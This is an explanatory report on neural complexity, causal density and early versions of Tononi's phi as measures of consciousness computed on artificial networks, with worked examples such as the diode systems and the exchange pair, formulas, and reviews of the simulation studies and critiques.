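# Neural complexity, causal density and early phi: measures of consciousness computed on artificial networks

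## What were these measures meant to capture?

Neural complexity, phi (written Φ) and causal density are numbers that neuroscientists compute from a network's activity or its wiring. Each is a different measure of how far the network's units behave in varied ways while still depending on one another. Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman introduced neural complexity in 1994. Tononi later developed phi, working with Sporns on the 2003 version and with David Balduzzi on the 2008 version. Anil Seth added causal density in 2005. All of these researchers suspected that this combination of variety and dependence is related to consciousness, and much of the early testing used simulated networks and robot controllers.

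Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1994) introduced neural complexity, the oldest of these measures, in *A measure for brain complexity*. They started from the observation that local areas of higher vertebrate brains differ in structure and function, yet the brain acts as a whole in perception and behaviour. They expressed this contrast in statistical terms. In a brain-like system, small groups of units should be relatively independent of one another, while large groups should depart strongly from independence. The case for connecting this pattern with consciousness rests on a separate argument about what experience is like.

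### The diode, the camera and the viewer

*An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) states that argument most plainly. A person sits in front of a blank screen and says "light" when it turns on and "dark" when it turns off. Next to the person, a photodiode (a simple light-sensitive component) beeps when the screen lights up. Both respond correctly every time, but presumably only the person sees anything.

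Tononi attributes the difference to the number of alternatives that each response rules out. The diode has two possible states, so its beep rules out only one other. The person could have been looking at any frame of any film ever made, and nearly every frame would have put them in a different state. Seeing plain light rules out all of those states, whether or not the person thinks of them. A system's differentiation is the number of distinct states it can be in.

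Differentiation isn't enough for consciousness, because a digital camera has an enormous amount of it. An idealised sensor chip made of one million diodes, each either on or off, has 2^1,000,000 possible states and would also enter a different one for every frame of a film, yet nobody thinks the camera is conscious. Tononi argues that the chip is really a million separate two-state devices. No diode affects any other, so the camera would work exactly as before if someone cut the chip into single diodes, whereas cutting up the relevant parts of a brain would be disastrous. Experience is also unified, in that a viewer can't see the colours of a scene apart from its shapes, or the left half of the visual field apart from the right. Tononi adds that severing the connections between the two hemispheres leaves two subjects, each with a smaller repertoire than the original person had. Integration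 is the degree to which the parts of a system depend on one another.

Tononi never puts a number on the viewer's differentiation, and the camera may well have more of it, since it can register a change in one pixel that no human eye would catch. The argument therefore needs integration to distinguish the viewer from the camera. It also takes a large step from experience to mechanism. Introspection, if one trusts it, shows that experiences are varied and unified. It takes a further assumption to conclude that the physical process behind them must be varied and unified in a matching sense, and another to conclude that any process with enough of both is conscious. Someone could grant everything about the diode and the camera without accepting either assumption. The thought experiments support fairly well the claim that neither property is enough alone.

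### The dynamic core, and level against content

In the late 1990s Edelman and Tononi applied the argument to brains in their dynamic core hypothesis. They proposed that conscious experience depends on a cluster of neurons, mostly in the cortex and the thalamus (a deep brain structure that exchanges signals with nearly all of the cortex), that interact much more strongly with each other than with the rest of the brain. The cluster's activity has to become highly integrated within a fraction of a second while remaining highly differentiated. The core is called dynamic because the same neuron can belong to it at one moment and not at the next, which makes it a process without fixed anatomical borders.

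The hypothesis could explain some otherwise puzzling facts. The cerebellum is as rich in neurons and connections as the cortex but seems to contribute little to consciousness, and the brain stays highly active in dreamless sleep. Overall activity is a poor index of consciousness in other conditions too. Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and complexity*, a review of brain measures, note that the brain's metabolic rate falls when people lose consciousness in deep sleep or under anaesthesia but rises when they lose it in a generalised seizure. If consciousness depends on integration and differentiation together, a brain could be active but unconscious because its neurons are all doing the same thing, or because each is doing something unrelated to the others.

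The hypothesis is mainly about how conscious a system is. Researchers call this conscious level, and it drops when a person falls into dreamless sleep. Conscious content is what the experience is of, such as red rather than blue, or a sound rather than a pain. Tononi treats level and content as separate problems, the quantity of consciousness and its quality. Neural complexity, phi and causal density each give a single number for a system, so they are candidates for measuring level but can't distinguish an experience of red from one of blue.

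Sarasso and colleagues define consciousness even more basically, as the capacity for any experience at all. They describe how researchers judge whether a person has it, using immediate reports from people who are awake, delayed reports from people who wake from dreams or ketamine anaesthesia, and small but reliable behavioural signs in brain-injured patients. Researchers can test a measure against this evidence in humans, but a simulated network of a few dozen units provides none of it.

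### Entropy and its relatives

To turn "varied" and "unified" into numbers, Tononi and his co-authors used information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. Seth instead based causal density on a statistical test of whether one signal's past helps predict another. Four definitions from information theory are enough for now.

Entropy, H, measures uncertainty about the state of a system. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible state and the sum runs over all of them. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a fair die has log₂ 6 ≈ 2.59 bits, and a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict.

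Mutual information (MI) is how much knowing the state of one part reduces uncertainty about another. It is calculated as MI(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(AB), where H(A) and H(B) are the entropies of the two parts and H(AB) is their entropy together. For a fair coin flip and an accurate written record of it, MI is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. For two unrelated fair coins, it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits.

Multi-information, I(X), extends the idea to any number of units. It is the sum of the units' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole. If someone tosses two fair coins and then places a third heads up if the first two match and tails up if they don't, the separate entropies add up to 3 bits, the whole has only 2, and I(X) = 1 bit, even though any two of the coins are independent. Multi-information therefore measures the total departure from independence, including dependence that no comparison of pairs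 would reveal. The 1994 paper and its successors call this quantity "integration", but this report uses "multi-information" to avoid confusion with the looser sense of integration above.

A bipartition divides a set of units into two parts. A set of n units has 2^(n−1) − 1 bipartitions, so four units have seven: four that separate one unit from the other three, and three that split the units two and two. Bipartitions provide a test of unity, because a system is not unified if it can be cut into two independent parts. The three coins pass this test, since separating any coin from the other two gives parts that share 1 bit.

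If the light on each diode in the camera's chip varied independently, the chip would have an entropy of 1,000,000 bits and a multi-information of zero, as Tononi's argument requires. But when the camera points at a face, neighbouring diodes mostly agree because they receive similar light. The mutual information between the two halves of the chip then rises well above zero, even though no diode affects any other. Tononi's claim about the camera concerns causes, whereas mutual information measures association from any source. He deals with this partly by asking the reader to imagine a system cut off from outside input, as the brain nearly is in dreaming, and partly by building interventions into phi. Calculating phi involves replacing the output of one part of the system with noise and observing the effect on the other.

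### From a wiring diagram to entropies

Coins have two states. The activity of a simulated neuron usually varies continuously, and estimating the probability of every joint state of even ten such units would take an absurd quantity of data. The usual way out is to assume that the activities follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. Entropy then depends only on the covariance matrix COV, a table that holds the variance of each unit on its diagonal and, off the diagonal, the extent to which each pair of units varies together:

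H = ½ ln((2πe)^N |COV|)

Here N is the number of units and |COV| is the determinant of the covariance matrix. For two units, the determinant is the product of the variances minus the square of the covariance. Because the logarithm is natural, the entropy is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). To find the entropy of a subset, one deletes the rows and columns of the other units and applies the formula to what remains.

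Two Gaussian units with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 each have an entropy of ½ ln(2πe) ≈ 1.419 nats. The determinant of their covariance matrix is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so their joint entropy is 2.694 nats, and their mutual information is 1.419 + 1.419 − 2.694 ≈ 0.144 nats. The entropy of a continuous variable changes with the units of measurement and can be negative. These effects cancel in the mutual information, which is one reason to prefer sums and differences of Gaussian entropies to the entropies themselves.

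The last step is to compute COV from the wiring. In the standard linear model, each unit's activity is a weighted sum of the activities that reach it, plus its own Gaussian noise. The weights form a connection matrix W, where W_ij is the strength of the connection from unit i to unit j. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman wrote the model as X(t) = X(t)·W + noise, with the same time t on both sides. In *Neural complexity and structural connectivity* (2009), Barnett and Buckley found this ambiguous. A toy case in which two units drive each other with weight 0.5 shows how much COV depends on the interpretation.

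- Read literally, as an equation that holds within one instant, it gives the two units a correlation of 0.8.
- Read as a step-by-step process, in which activity at one step feeds the next, it gives a correlation of exactly zero.
- Rewritten for continuous time, it gives 0.5.

The same wiring diagram thus yields almost any degree of association, depending on how the model treats time. Barnett, Buckley and Bullock (2010), in *A Graph Theoretic Interpretation of Neural Complexity*, report an error in the 1994 calculation of the covariance. They say the error is easy to correct, but that the corrected step-by-step model is probably too unrealistic and leads to conclusions its originators would not have wanted. They recommend the continuous version instead, a multivariate Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process in which each unit's activity constantly decays and receives weighted input from the other units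 and random noise.

For that process the covariance matrix is the solution of a Lyapunov equation, a type of matrix equation for which fast numerical methods exist:

2 COV = Id + Wᵀ COV + COV W

Id is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The equation is simple enough to solve by hand for the two units above. By symmetry they have the same variance v, and their covariance is c. The equation reduces to 2v = 1 + c and 2c = v, so v = 2/3 and c = 1/3, a correlation of 0.5. Putting these values into the entropy formula gives 0.144 nats, as in the earlier example.

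A fixed covariance exists only if the activity settles into a steady statistical pattern. This requires every eigenvalue of W (a number that expresses how strongly the connections amplify a particular pattern of activity) to have a real part below 1. For two units that drive each other equally, this means a weight below 1 in size. Above that, activity grows without limit.

### A pair of units to calculate with

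This procedure needs the full connection matrix, which nobody has for any sizable living brain. In an artificial network, the researcher knows every connection, can record every unit for as long as necessary, and can overwrite any unit's output to see what changes elsewhere. Researchers who wanted to find out how these measures behave therefore turned early to simulations, including very small ones.

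The exchange pair is a network of two units, A and B, each of which is either 0 or 1. At every time step, A copies B's previous state and B copies A's. Each copy goes wrong 10% of the time, and the two errors are independent. The rows of this table are the pair's present state (A first, then B), the columns are its next state, and the entries are probabilities.

| Now | next 00 | next 01 | next 10 | next 11 |
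|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 01 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 11 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

From state 01, for instance, the most likely next state is 10, because each unit copies the other's value and both copies succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Every column adds up to 1, as every row does, so if the four states are equally likely now, they will stay equally likely. The pair also approaches this distribution from any starting point. If A and B begin in perfect agreement, the correlation between them is multiplied by 0.64 at each step, leaving about 1% of it after ten steps. In the long run, the pair is in each of the states 00, 01, 10 and 11 a quarter of the time. Each unit then has 1 bit of entropy and the two together have 2 bits, so their mutual information at any single moment is zero, meaning that A's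 current state doesn't help in guessing B's.

Yet each unit strongly influences the other. Setting B to 1 makes A 1 at the next step with probability 0.9, and setting B to 0 lowers that probability to 0.1. The influence takes one step to arrive, and by then B has updated too. The linear model, read step by step, gave a correlation of zero for the same reason. A and B influence each other but are uncorrelated at any given moment, the opposite of the diodes in a camera pointed at a face. Any statistic computed from snapshots alone will therefore be the same for this pair as for two coins tossed independently.

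## How is neural complexity calculated, and which networks score high?

Neural complexity, C_N, is a statistic computed from snapshots. To calculate it for a network of n units, one splits the network into two parts and works out the mutual information between them. One repeats this for every bipartition, averages the results over subsets of the same size (single units against the rest, pairs against the rest, and so on), and adds up the averages:

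C_N(X) = Σ ⟨MI(X_k ; X − X_k)⟩, for k from 1 to n/2

X_k is a subset of k units, X − X_k is the rest of the network, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all subsets of that size. If the units have discrete states, the mutual information between two parts can't exceed the entropy of either. A bipartition therefore adds a lot to the score only if both parts can be in many states and their states are statistically dependent.

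Barnett and colleagues work with an equivalent form based on multi-information:

C_N(X) = Σ [(k/n) · I(X) − ⟨I(X_k)⟩], for k from 1 to n − 1

If dependence were spread evenly across a network, a quarter of the units would hold a quarter of the multi-information. C_N adds up how far subsets of each size fall short of that proportional share. C_N is high when small groups of units are nearly independent and dependence appears only in larger groups, the pattern Tononi, Sporns and Edelman attributed to brains.

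The two forms agree for an odd number of units. For an even number, they agree only if the first form gives the middle size, k = n/2, half weight, because the second form equals half the sum of the average mutual information over all sizes from 1 to n − 1. In a four-unit network, sizes 1 and 3 describe the same bipartitions, so their two halves add up to one full term. Size 2 appears only once in the sum, so it gets half weight. Some published versions of the first form give the middle size full weight, so scores from different papers aren't always comparable.

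### Four diodes

The following four systems are illustrations, not published results. Each has four diodes, A to D, and each diode is on half the time.

- **Independent.** Each diode faces its own randomly flickering lamp.
- **Identical.** All four diodes face the same lamp.
- **Two pairs.** A and B face one lamp, and C and D face another.
- **Mixed.** A and B face separate lamps, C is on whenever A and B match, and D always copies A.

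All quantities in the table are in bits. The "weakest cut" is the lowest mutual information across any of the seven bipartitions. The last column is for an approximation explained below.

| System | Joint entropy | MI, one against three | MI, two against two (average) | Weakest cut | C_N | C(X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Identical | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
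| Two pairs | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Mixed | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1 | 1.83 | 2 |

In the two-pairs system, separating any one diode from the rest gives 1 bit, because the diode it matches is on the other side. There are three ways to split the diodes two and two. Separating AB from CD gives 0 bits, since the lamps are unrelated. The other two splits break up both pairs and give 2 bits each, so the average is 4/3 bits. This average gets half weight, so it adds 0.67 to the 1 bit from the single diodes, for a total of 1.67 bits. In the second form, the multi-information of the whole is 2 bits, and the shortfalls for sizes 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5, which also add up to 1.67.

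A network in two disconnected pieces thus outranks one in which every unit depends on every other. The two-pairs system isn't unified, because one of its cuts crosses no dependence, but C_N averages that zero with the high values from the other cuts. The 2003 version of phi avoids this by looking for a system's weakest link instead of averaging. The mixed system has no zero cut and scores higher still, so C_N doesn't always favor a network in pieces, but it can't be used to tell whether a network is in pieces.

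The score also doesn't depend on any diode affecting another. In the two-pairs system, the diodes are statistically dependent only because of the lamps, as a camera's diodes are when it points at a face, yet this system scores higher than the identical one. *A probabilistic study of neural complexity* (Buzzi and Zambotti, 2009) proved that the score is zero only when all the units are statistically independent, so any dependence, whatever its source, makes it greater than zero.

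They also showed that the disconnected-pieces result is general. If one divides C_N by n + 1, which the 1994 definition doesn't do, the score of two independent systems taken together is the sum of their separate scores. Two people who never interact would therefore score higher as one system than either would alone. Without the division the effect is larger, and adding an independent duplicate to a large network nearly quadruples its score. The dynamic core hypothesis suggests avoiding this by first finding the strongly interacting cluster and then measuring complexity only inside it, but finding the cluster requires another method.

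Buzzi and Zambotti's other main result is more favourable to the measure. After the division by n + 1, the highest possible score for systems in general grows in proportion to the number of units. It grows more slowly if the units are statistically interchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Large systems with the highest scores must therefore have units that play different roles, which fits the original idea of a brain made of specialised areas.

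### The cheaper version

The number of bipartitions roughly doubles with each added unit. A network of 32 units has 2,147,483,647 of them. In 1998 Tononi, Edelman and Sporns put forward an approximation, C(X), that considers only the bipartitions that separate a single unit from all the others:

C(X) = H(X) − Σ H(x_i | X − x_i)

H(x_i | X − x_i) is the uncertainty that remains about unit i when one knows the state of every other unit. C(X) is the entropy of the whole system minus the sum of these uncertainties over all units. For Gaussian activity, calculating C(X) takes the entropy of the whole network and its entropy with each unit left out in turn, so 32 units require 33 entropy calculations.

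This shortcut fails to separate some systems, as the last column of the table shows. C(X) gives 2 bits both to the two unconnected pairs and to the mixed system, because each diode in both systems is perfectly predictable from the rest. Only a cut that divides the diodes two and two would show that the pairs are unconnected, and C(X) never makes that cut. C(X) also scores the two pairs twice as high as the identical system, while C_N scores them only slightly higher.

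### What a snapshot misses

The exchange pair has only one bipartition, and its two parts share no mutual information at any single moment, so C_N and C(X) are both zero. Four unconnected diodes in front of two lamps score 1.67 bits.

A time lag would reveal the influence. B's next state matches A's present state nine times in ten, so the mutual information between A now and B one step later is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and the same holds from B to A. C_N misses this because it compares parts only at the same instant. In real networks this matters less when activity changes slowly compared with the time signals take to travel, because the activity that caused an effect is still present when the effect occurs. It matters a great deal when units communicate by brief pulses.

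Mutual information is also symmetric, so a network in which A drives B can get the same score as one in which B drives A, or one in which a third unit drives both.

### The simulated cortex of 1994

The 1994 paper applied the measure to simulated areas of cortex. The researchers varied the wiring and found four features that went with high C_N, as the abstract of *A measure for brain complexity* lists them:

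- a high density of connections
- strong local connections that bind cells into groups
- patchy connections among the groups, so that a group connects to some of the others and skips the rest
- many reciprocal connections, in which two units or groups each send signals to the other

All four are characteristic of real cortex. The paper also included a more abstract demonstration, using a covariance matrix that the researchers specified directly instead of deriving it from wiring. Correlations between units weakened with distance, and complexity was highest when they weakened at an intermediate rate. When correlations weaken very steeply, the units are nearly independent, and when they weaken very gradually, the units all do the same thing.

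Fernández, Ríos-Lago and colleagues, in *The correlation between white-matter microstructure and the complexity of spontaneous brain activity*, quote the 1994 paper's claim that high integration (that paper's term for multi-information) is "a necessary although not sufficient condition for complexity". They contrast this with a 1996 simulation by Karl Friston, in which complexity rose as a network became more disconnected. Friston used a different measure, the correlation dimension, which roughly estimates how many independent oscillators produce a signal. This measure reflects only differentiation, so the two results don't conflict. A claim about how wiring affects "complexity" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which measure was used.

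Barnett and colleagues identified a fault in the covariance calculation behind the 1994 results. The results also show only an association between cortex-like wiring and higher C_N in a model of cortex. This supports the claim that C_N captures something about cortical organisation, but is not evidence that it captures something about consciousness.

In 1996 Tononi, Sporns and Edelman extended the idea to networks that receive input. Their matching complexity is the change in C_N when a network receives signals from its environment, minus the complexity those signals would produce without the network's internal connections. In simulations it was low when the internal wiring was random and high when the wiring amplified the correlations that the input tended to produce. A positive value means that a stimulus causes more interaction inside the network than the stimulus itself contains. They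 designed the measure for brains that have adapted to their surroundings, and the same interest in adaptation later led researchers to compute complexity in networks that control bodies.

### Breeding networks for complexity

The 1994 study started from cortical wiring and measured its complexity. In 2000, Sporns, Tononi and Edelman instead selected networks for their scores and then examined the resulting wiring. They began with 10 random networks, each with 32 units and 256 directed connections, about a quarter of the 992 possible. In each generation they slightly rewired the networks, scored them and kept the best as parents of the next. They ran separate searches, selecting for entropy, multi-information or complexity.

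Selecting for complexity produced densely linked groups of units joined by relatively few links, many of them reciprocal. Selecting for entropy or multi-information did not produce this pattern. The complex networks were also small-world networks, which Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz described in 1998. In these, a unit's neighbours tend to be linked to each other, as in a regular grid, yet only a few steps separate any two units, as in a random network. *Evolutionary Selection of Network Structure and Function* (Yaeger et al., 2010) describes the correlation between small-world structure and complexity in these networks as high.

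The researchers then examined published wiring diagrams of the macaque's visual cortex and the cat's cortex, in which each unit is a cortical area and each connection a known pathway. Both diagrams resembled the networks selected for complexity more than those selected for the other two targets, and both produced highly complex activity when simulated.

This is better evidence than the 1994 simulations because nobody built cortical features into the starting networks. Every network also had the same number of connections, so the higher scores didn't come from adding more. But the agreement with cortex has other possible explanations. Long pathways take a lot of energy and material to grow and maintain, and a brain that limited them for that reason would also end up with dense local groups and few long links.

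*Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* objects to the result of the network optimisation studies. It argues that modules are a sign of segregation, and that a modular network can combine information from its modules only through global synchrony, which is inefficient. The diodes show how a measure could favour modules anyway, since C_N rises with dependence within groups whether or not anything connects the groups. However, the networks bred for complexity did keep some links between their groups.

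### Why loops and triangles raise the score

Simulations can find features that go with high scores, but a formula can explain why they do. Barnett and Buckley derived one for the continuous-time Gaussian model. When connections are weak, C_N is approximately

C_N ≈ (n + 1)/48 · Σ (W_ij² + W_ij · W_ji)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different units. Because of the squared term, every connection adds to the sum, whether its weight is positive or negative. The product term is zero for a one-way connection, but it doubles the contribution of a reciprocal pair with equal weights, so the pair adds as much as four one-way connections of the same strength. This explains the effect of reciprocal wiring reported in 1994.

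For two units that drive each other with weight 0.5, the approximation gives 0.0625 nats, and the exact value is 0.072 (half of the 0.144 nats of mutual information, since n/2 is the only subset size). At weight 0.1 the two differ by about half a percent. If one unit excites the other with weight 0.5 and the other inhibits it with weight −0.5, the terms in the approximation cancel to zero, and the exact score is also zero. Loops of excitation and inhibition are common in brains, but C_N doesn't detect this one, just as it doesn't detect the exchange pair.

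The next level of approximation involves triangles. Barnett and colleagues drew connection weights at random from one distribution, which let them translate the formula into counts of small wiring patterns. On average, two types of triangle add equally to the score. In one, activity can travel round a loop back to its starting point. In the other, unit 1 drives units 2 and 3, and unit 2 also drives unit 3, so activity can't return to unit 1. C_N doesn't distinguish the two at this level, which matters to anyone who thinks consciousness depends on feedback. If positive and negative weights balance out on average, reciprocal pairs and triangles contribute nothing, and the approximation depends only on the number of connections and the spread of their strengths.

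Barnett and colleagues then placed the units in a ring and made connections less likely with distance. Reciprocal connections become steadily rarer as the wiring spreads out. Triangles are most common when each extra step round the ring cuts the chance of a connection to a third of its previous value. Networks that average more than three connections per unit can't have such a steep decline, because the chance of connecting to an immediate neighbour would exceed 1. Under some conditions complexity peaks when the decline is of intermediate steepness, as in the 1994 demonstration. Reciprocal pairs and triangles are both scarce in a large random network with no spatial order, so local wiring has an advantage.

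In *Spatial Embedding and Complexity: The Small-World is Not Enough*, Buckley and Bullock tried to separate the effects of spatial layout on a network's activity from its effects on the network's structure. Researchers still use the measure to study spatial layout. *Distance-dependent connectivity in the brain facilitates high dynamical and structural complexity* applies it to the possible evolutionary benefit of wiring that depends on distance.

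Because of the squared term in the formula, doubling every weight roughly quadruples the score of a weakly connected network, even though its wiring diagram is the same. Barnett and Buckley therefore recommend rescaling each network's weights before comparing networks, so that the largest eigenvalue of every connection matrix has the same size.

The way connection weights are scaled can reverse which network scores higher. For example, 32 units can be fully connected or split into 16 isolated reciprocal pairs. If every connection has the same weight, the fully connected network scores 31 times as high as the pairs, because it has 31 times as many connections. But if the weights are rescaled so that each unit receives the same total weight in both networks, the pairs score 31 times as high. The 1994 finding that dense connections go with high complexity therefore can't be read as a general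 rule without knowing what the researchers held constant.

In *A topological approach to neural complexity*, De Lucia, Bottaccio and colleagues had earlier derived a fast formula for C_N from the step-by-step model. Barnett and colleagues object that the formula treats each subset as an isolated network, whereas C_N requires the statistics of each subset within the whole network. This mistake produces terms that depend on the square of the connection weights, while the correct leading terms for the step-by-step model depend on the fourth power. For a weight of 0.1, the square is 0.01 and the fourth power is 0.0001. The correct power is higher because direct influence arrives a step late, so units become correlated at the same instant only through indirect routes, such as shared input.

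### Small-world networks that spike

The Gaussian model has smooth activity, so it was unclear whether its results would carry over to spiking neural networks, whose units communicate by discrete, timed pulses. In *Dynamical Complexity in Small-World Networks of Spiking Neurons* (2008), Shanahan built spiking networks from separate, densely connected clusters, then randomly rewired connections to run between clusters, with a set probability. At a probability of zero, the clusters stay isolated. As the probability rises, the network loses its clusters and approaches a random network. Small-world networks lie between these extremes.

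Shanahan used causal density instead of C_N because causal density compares activity at different times. Pulses from one cluster affect another after delays, which spreads the evidence of their interaction over time, and much of it would not show up in C_N.

His results broadly supported the idea that small-world wiring promotes complexity, but only within a narrow range of the wiring settings he tried, so a small-world network does not necessarily score high. Inside that range, networks with higher complexity tended to have less phase synchrony, meaning that their clusters oscillated less in step. This is some evidence against the claim that modular networks can integrate only through global synchrony. However, the evidence comes from one family of networks and one measure, and causal density and C_N can disagree about the same activity.

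### One number for a whole recording

C_N also assumes stationarity, meaning that the probabilities of the network's states don't change over time. Estimating those probabilities takes many samples, which the researcher pools as though they came from the same process. But the dynamic core is supposed to change its membership within a fraction of a second.

Suppose the four diodes spend half their time all facing one lamp and the other half facing separate lamps. Their C_N is 1.5 bits in the first condition and zero in the second. Pooling the whole recording gives about 0.53 bits, which is lower than the 0.75-bit average of the two conditions.

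## How was phi calculated in 2003, and what changed by 2008?

Neural complexity misses the delayed influence in the exchange pair and increases when diodes merely share a lamp. Phi avoids both problems because it is calculated by intervening in the network. In *Measuring information integration*, Tononi and Sporns (2003) defined phi as a capacity, the amount of information that the parts of a system could exchange. Their quantity, capacity Φ, has a capital letter, while the 2008 quantity, state-based φ, has a small letter and a different definition.

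### The 2003 procedure

To find Φ, a researcher goes through these steps:

1. Choose a subset S of the network's units and split it into two parts, A and B.
2. Replace the outputs of A with independent noise at maximum entropy, so that every pattern A could send is equally likely.
3. Measure the mutual information between the noise and B's responses. This is the effective information from A to B, EI(A→B) = MI(A^Hmax ; B).
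4. Do the same from B to A, and add the two results to get EI(A↔B).
5. Repeat this for every bipartition of S, dividing each total by the maximum entropy of A or of B, whichever is lower. The bipartition with the lowest result is the minimum information bipartition, the system's weakest link.
6. Report EI(A↔B) for that bipartition, without the division, as Φ(S).
7. Repeat the whole process for every subset of two or more units. Discard any subset that lies inside a larger one with higher Φ. The remaining subsets with Φ above zero are the complexes, and the one with the highest Φ is the main complex.

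Once noise replaces A's outputs, B can no longer affect what A sends, so any information they still share must come from A's effects on B. The noise also includes patterns that A would never produce on its own. Noise in one half of a camera's chip changes nothing in the other half, so effective information is zero for the camera, and Φ is zero for all four diode systems.

Strong connections alone don't give high effective information. Suppose A and B each have two binary units. If each unit in B copies a different unit in A, EI(A→B) is 2 bits. If both units in B switch on whenever either unit in A is on, B has only two responses, and EI(A→B) falls to 0.81 bits. A can also affect B indirectly, through units outside the subset, as in the schematic in *Measuring information integration*.

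### Scoring the exchange pair

The exchange pair has only one bipartition. When a fair random bit replaces A's output, EI(A→B) is 0.53 bits, the same as the time-lagged mutual information, because A's output was already 0 or 1 with equal probability. EI(B→A) is also 0.53 bits by symmetry, so Φ is their sum, 1.06 bits.

These figures assume that the noise acts at one time step and the researcher reads the response at the next. Reading it at the same instant would give zero. Reading it two steps after a single burst of noise would also give zero, because the signal would have returned to the unit it started from. Reading it after three steps would give about 0.20 bits in each direction, because the signal would have passed through three error-prone copies. Tononi uses the time scale at which Φ is highest, which here is one step. He expects the peak in brains to fall between tens and hundreds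 of milliseconds. Stimulating half the brain would have no effect on the other half within a tenth of a millisecond, and after a second or more the brain's activity would be largely independent of the stimulus.

Two exchange pairs with no connection between them, A with B and C with D, show how the search for complexes works. Cutting between the pairs gives zero in both directions, so Φ is zero for all four units. Any three units include one without its partner, so their Φ is also zero. The only complexes are AB and CD, each with a Φ of 1.06 bits. Φ thus separates unconnected pairs automatically, which neural complexity can't do.

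If a fifth unit, E, copies A with the same error rate but sends nothing back, cutting E off from A and B gives 0.53 bits in one direction and zero in the other. Φ for the three units is therefore 0.53 bits, which is lower than the pair's 1.06 bits, so the pair remains the main complex. Tononi uses this to explain why parts of the brain can receive information from the conscious system without becoming part of it.

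### Why the division matters

Without step 5, the search would favour lopsided cuts. In a network of eight binary units, cutting off one unit can give at most 2 bits, 1 in each direction, while cutting the network in half can give up to 8. The smallest total would therefore often come from cutting off a single unit, even in a network that falls naturally into halves. The division makes the cuts comparable, and *Measuring Integrated Information*, a later comparison of phi measures, gives the same reason for it.

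The division can also make Φ fall when connections get stronger. Suppose cutting one unit out of a four-unit binary network gives 1.5 bits, and the weakest cut into halves gives 2.9 bits. Dividing by 1 and 2 gives 1.5 and 1.45, so the cut into halves is the weakest link and Φ is 2.9 bits. If slightly stronger connections between the halves raise their total to 3.1 bits, the normalised value becomes 1.55. The single-unit cut is then the weakest link, and Φ drops to 1.5 bits. Tononi and Sporns's abstract describes Φ as the minimum effective information that two complementary parts can exchange, but that is true only when the normalised minimum and the plain minimum fall on the same cut.

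### Bits in continuous networks

Tononi and Sporns calculated phi on linear Gaussian networks with eight units, the same kind of model used in the 1994 work on neural complexity. A continuous unit has no maximum entropy unless something limits its range, so the noise sources have a maximum variance, which appears explicitly in the formulas in *A new measure based on degree distribution*.

In a continuous network the number of bits therefore depends heavily on the assumed noise. Suppose one unit drives another with weight 0.5 and the injected noise has variance 1. The effective information is ½ log₂(1 + 0.25/v), where v is the variance of the receiving unit's own background noise. The connection carries about 7.3 bits if v is 0.00001 and 0.9 bits if v is 0.1. Eight binary units can't have a Φ above 8 bits, but eight nearly noiseless continuous units can have a Φ several times that. A score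 of 74 bits from a Gaussian network therefore can't be compared with 1.06 bits from the exchange pair.

### Networks bred for Φ

An eight-unit network has 247 subsets of two or more units, with 3,025 bipartitions in total. Tononi and Sporns searched all of them, which soon becomes impossible as networks grow. They then looked for wiring that gave high Φ, as Sporns, Tononi and Edelman had done for neural complexity in 2000.

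In one search, an evolutionary algorithm rewired a network of eight units with 16 connections, each with a weight of 0.25. The winning network in *Measuring information integration* had these features:

- every unit had two incoming and two outgoing connections
- the arrangement of connections differed from unit to unit
- few pairs of units had connections in both directions

These networks had few reciprocal links, whereas the networks bred for neural complexity had many. Φ depends on the weakest cut, so a network with few connections probably does better by linking each unit to several different partners than by using two connections on the same pair. Both measures should be high when a network combines variety with dependence, but they favoured different wiring.

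Tononi and Sporns also varied how far connections reached while holding the total connection weight constant. When each unit connected only to itself, the network was eight independent modules and Φ was zero. When every unit connected almost equally to every other, Φ was low. *Measuring information integration* reports that Φ peaked between these extremes, where the units interacted in varied ways. Neural complexity had shown a similar peak in the 1994 study.

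Background noise also affected which wiring gave the highest Φ. In *Measuring information integration*, the optimised network became sparse when the researchers increased the noise, probably because a few strong connections carry more information through noise than many weak ones. Statements about which wiring gives high Φ therefore need to include the noise level, just as statements about neural complexity need to include how the researcher scaled the weights.

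### Tononi's theory of 2004

In 2004 Tononi turned the measure into a theory of consciousness. He proposed that consciousness is a system's capacity to integrate information, that the Φ of a complex is the quantity of its consciousness, and that each complex is a separate subject of experience. He described information integration as a basic physical property, like mass or charge, that any system can have, whatever its material. If he is right, consciousness comes in degrees, most natural and artificial systems have at least a little, and engineers could build a conscious artifact by giving it a complex with high Φ.

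Tononi also addressed the quality of experience, meaning what an experience is like. He listed the effective information from every subset of a complex to every other subset in a table called the effective information matrix. He claimed that these relations determine the quality of the experience, while the current activity of the units determines which experience occurs.

He illustrated this with two networks of four units. In the first, unit 1 sends equal connections to the other three. In the second, the units form a chain in which 1 drives 2, 2 drives 3 and 3 drives 4. Both have a Φ of 10 bits, but their matrices differ. In the chain's matrix, the effective information from units 1 and 3 to units 2 and 4 is twice as large as any other nonzero entry, because only this division has two connections carrying different signals in the same direction. The first network's matrix has more zeros.

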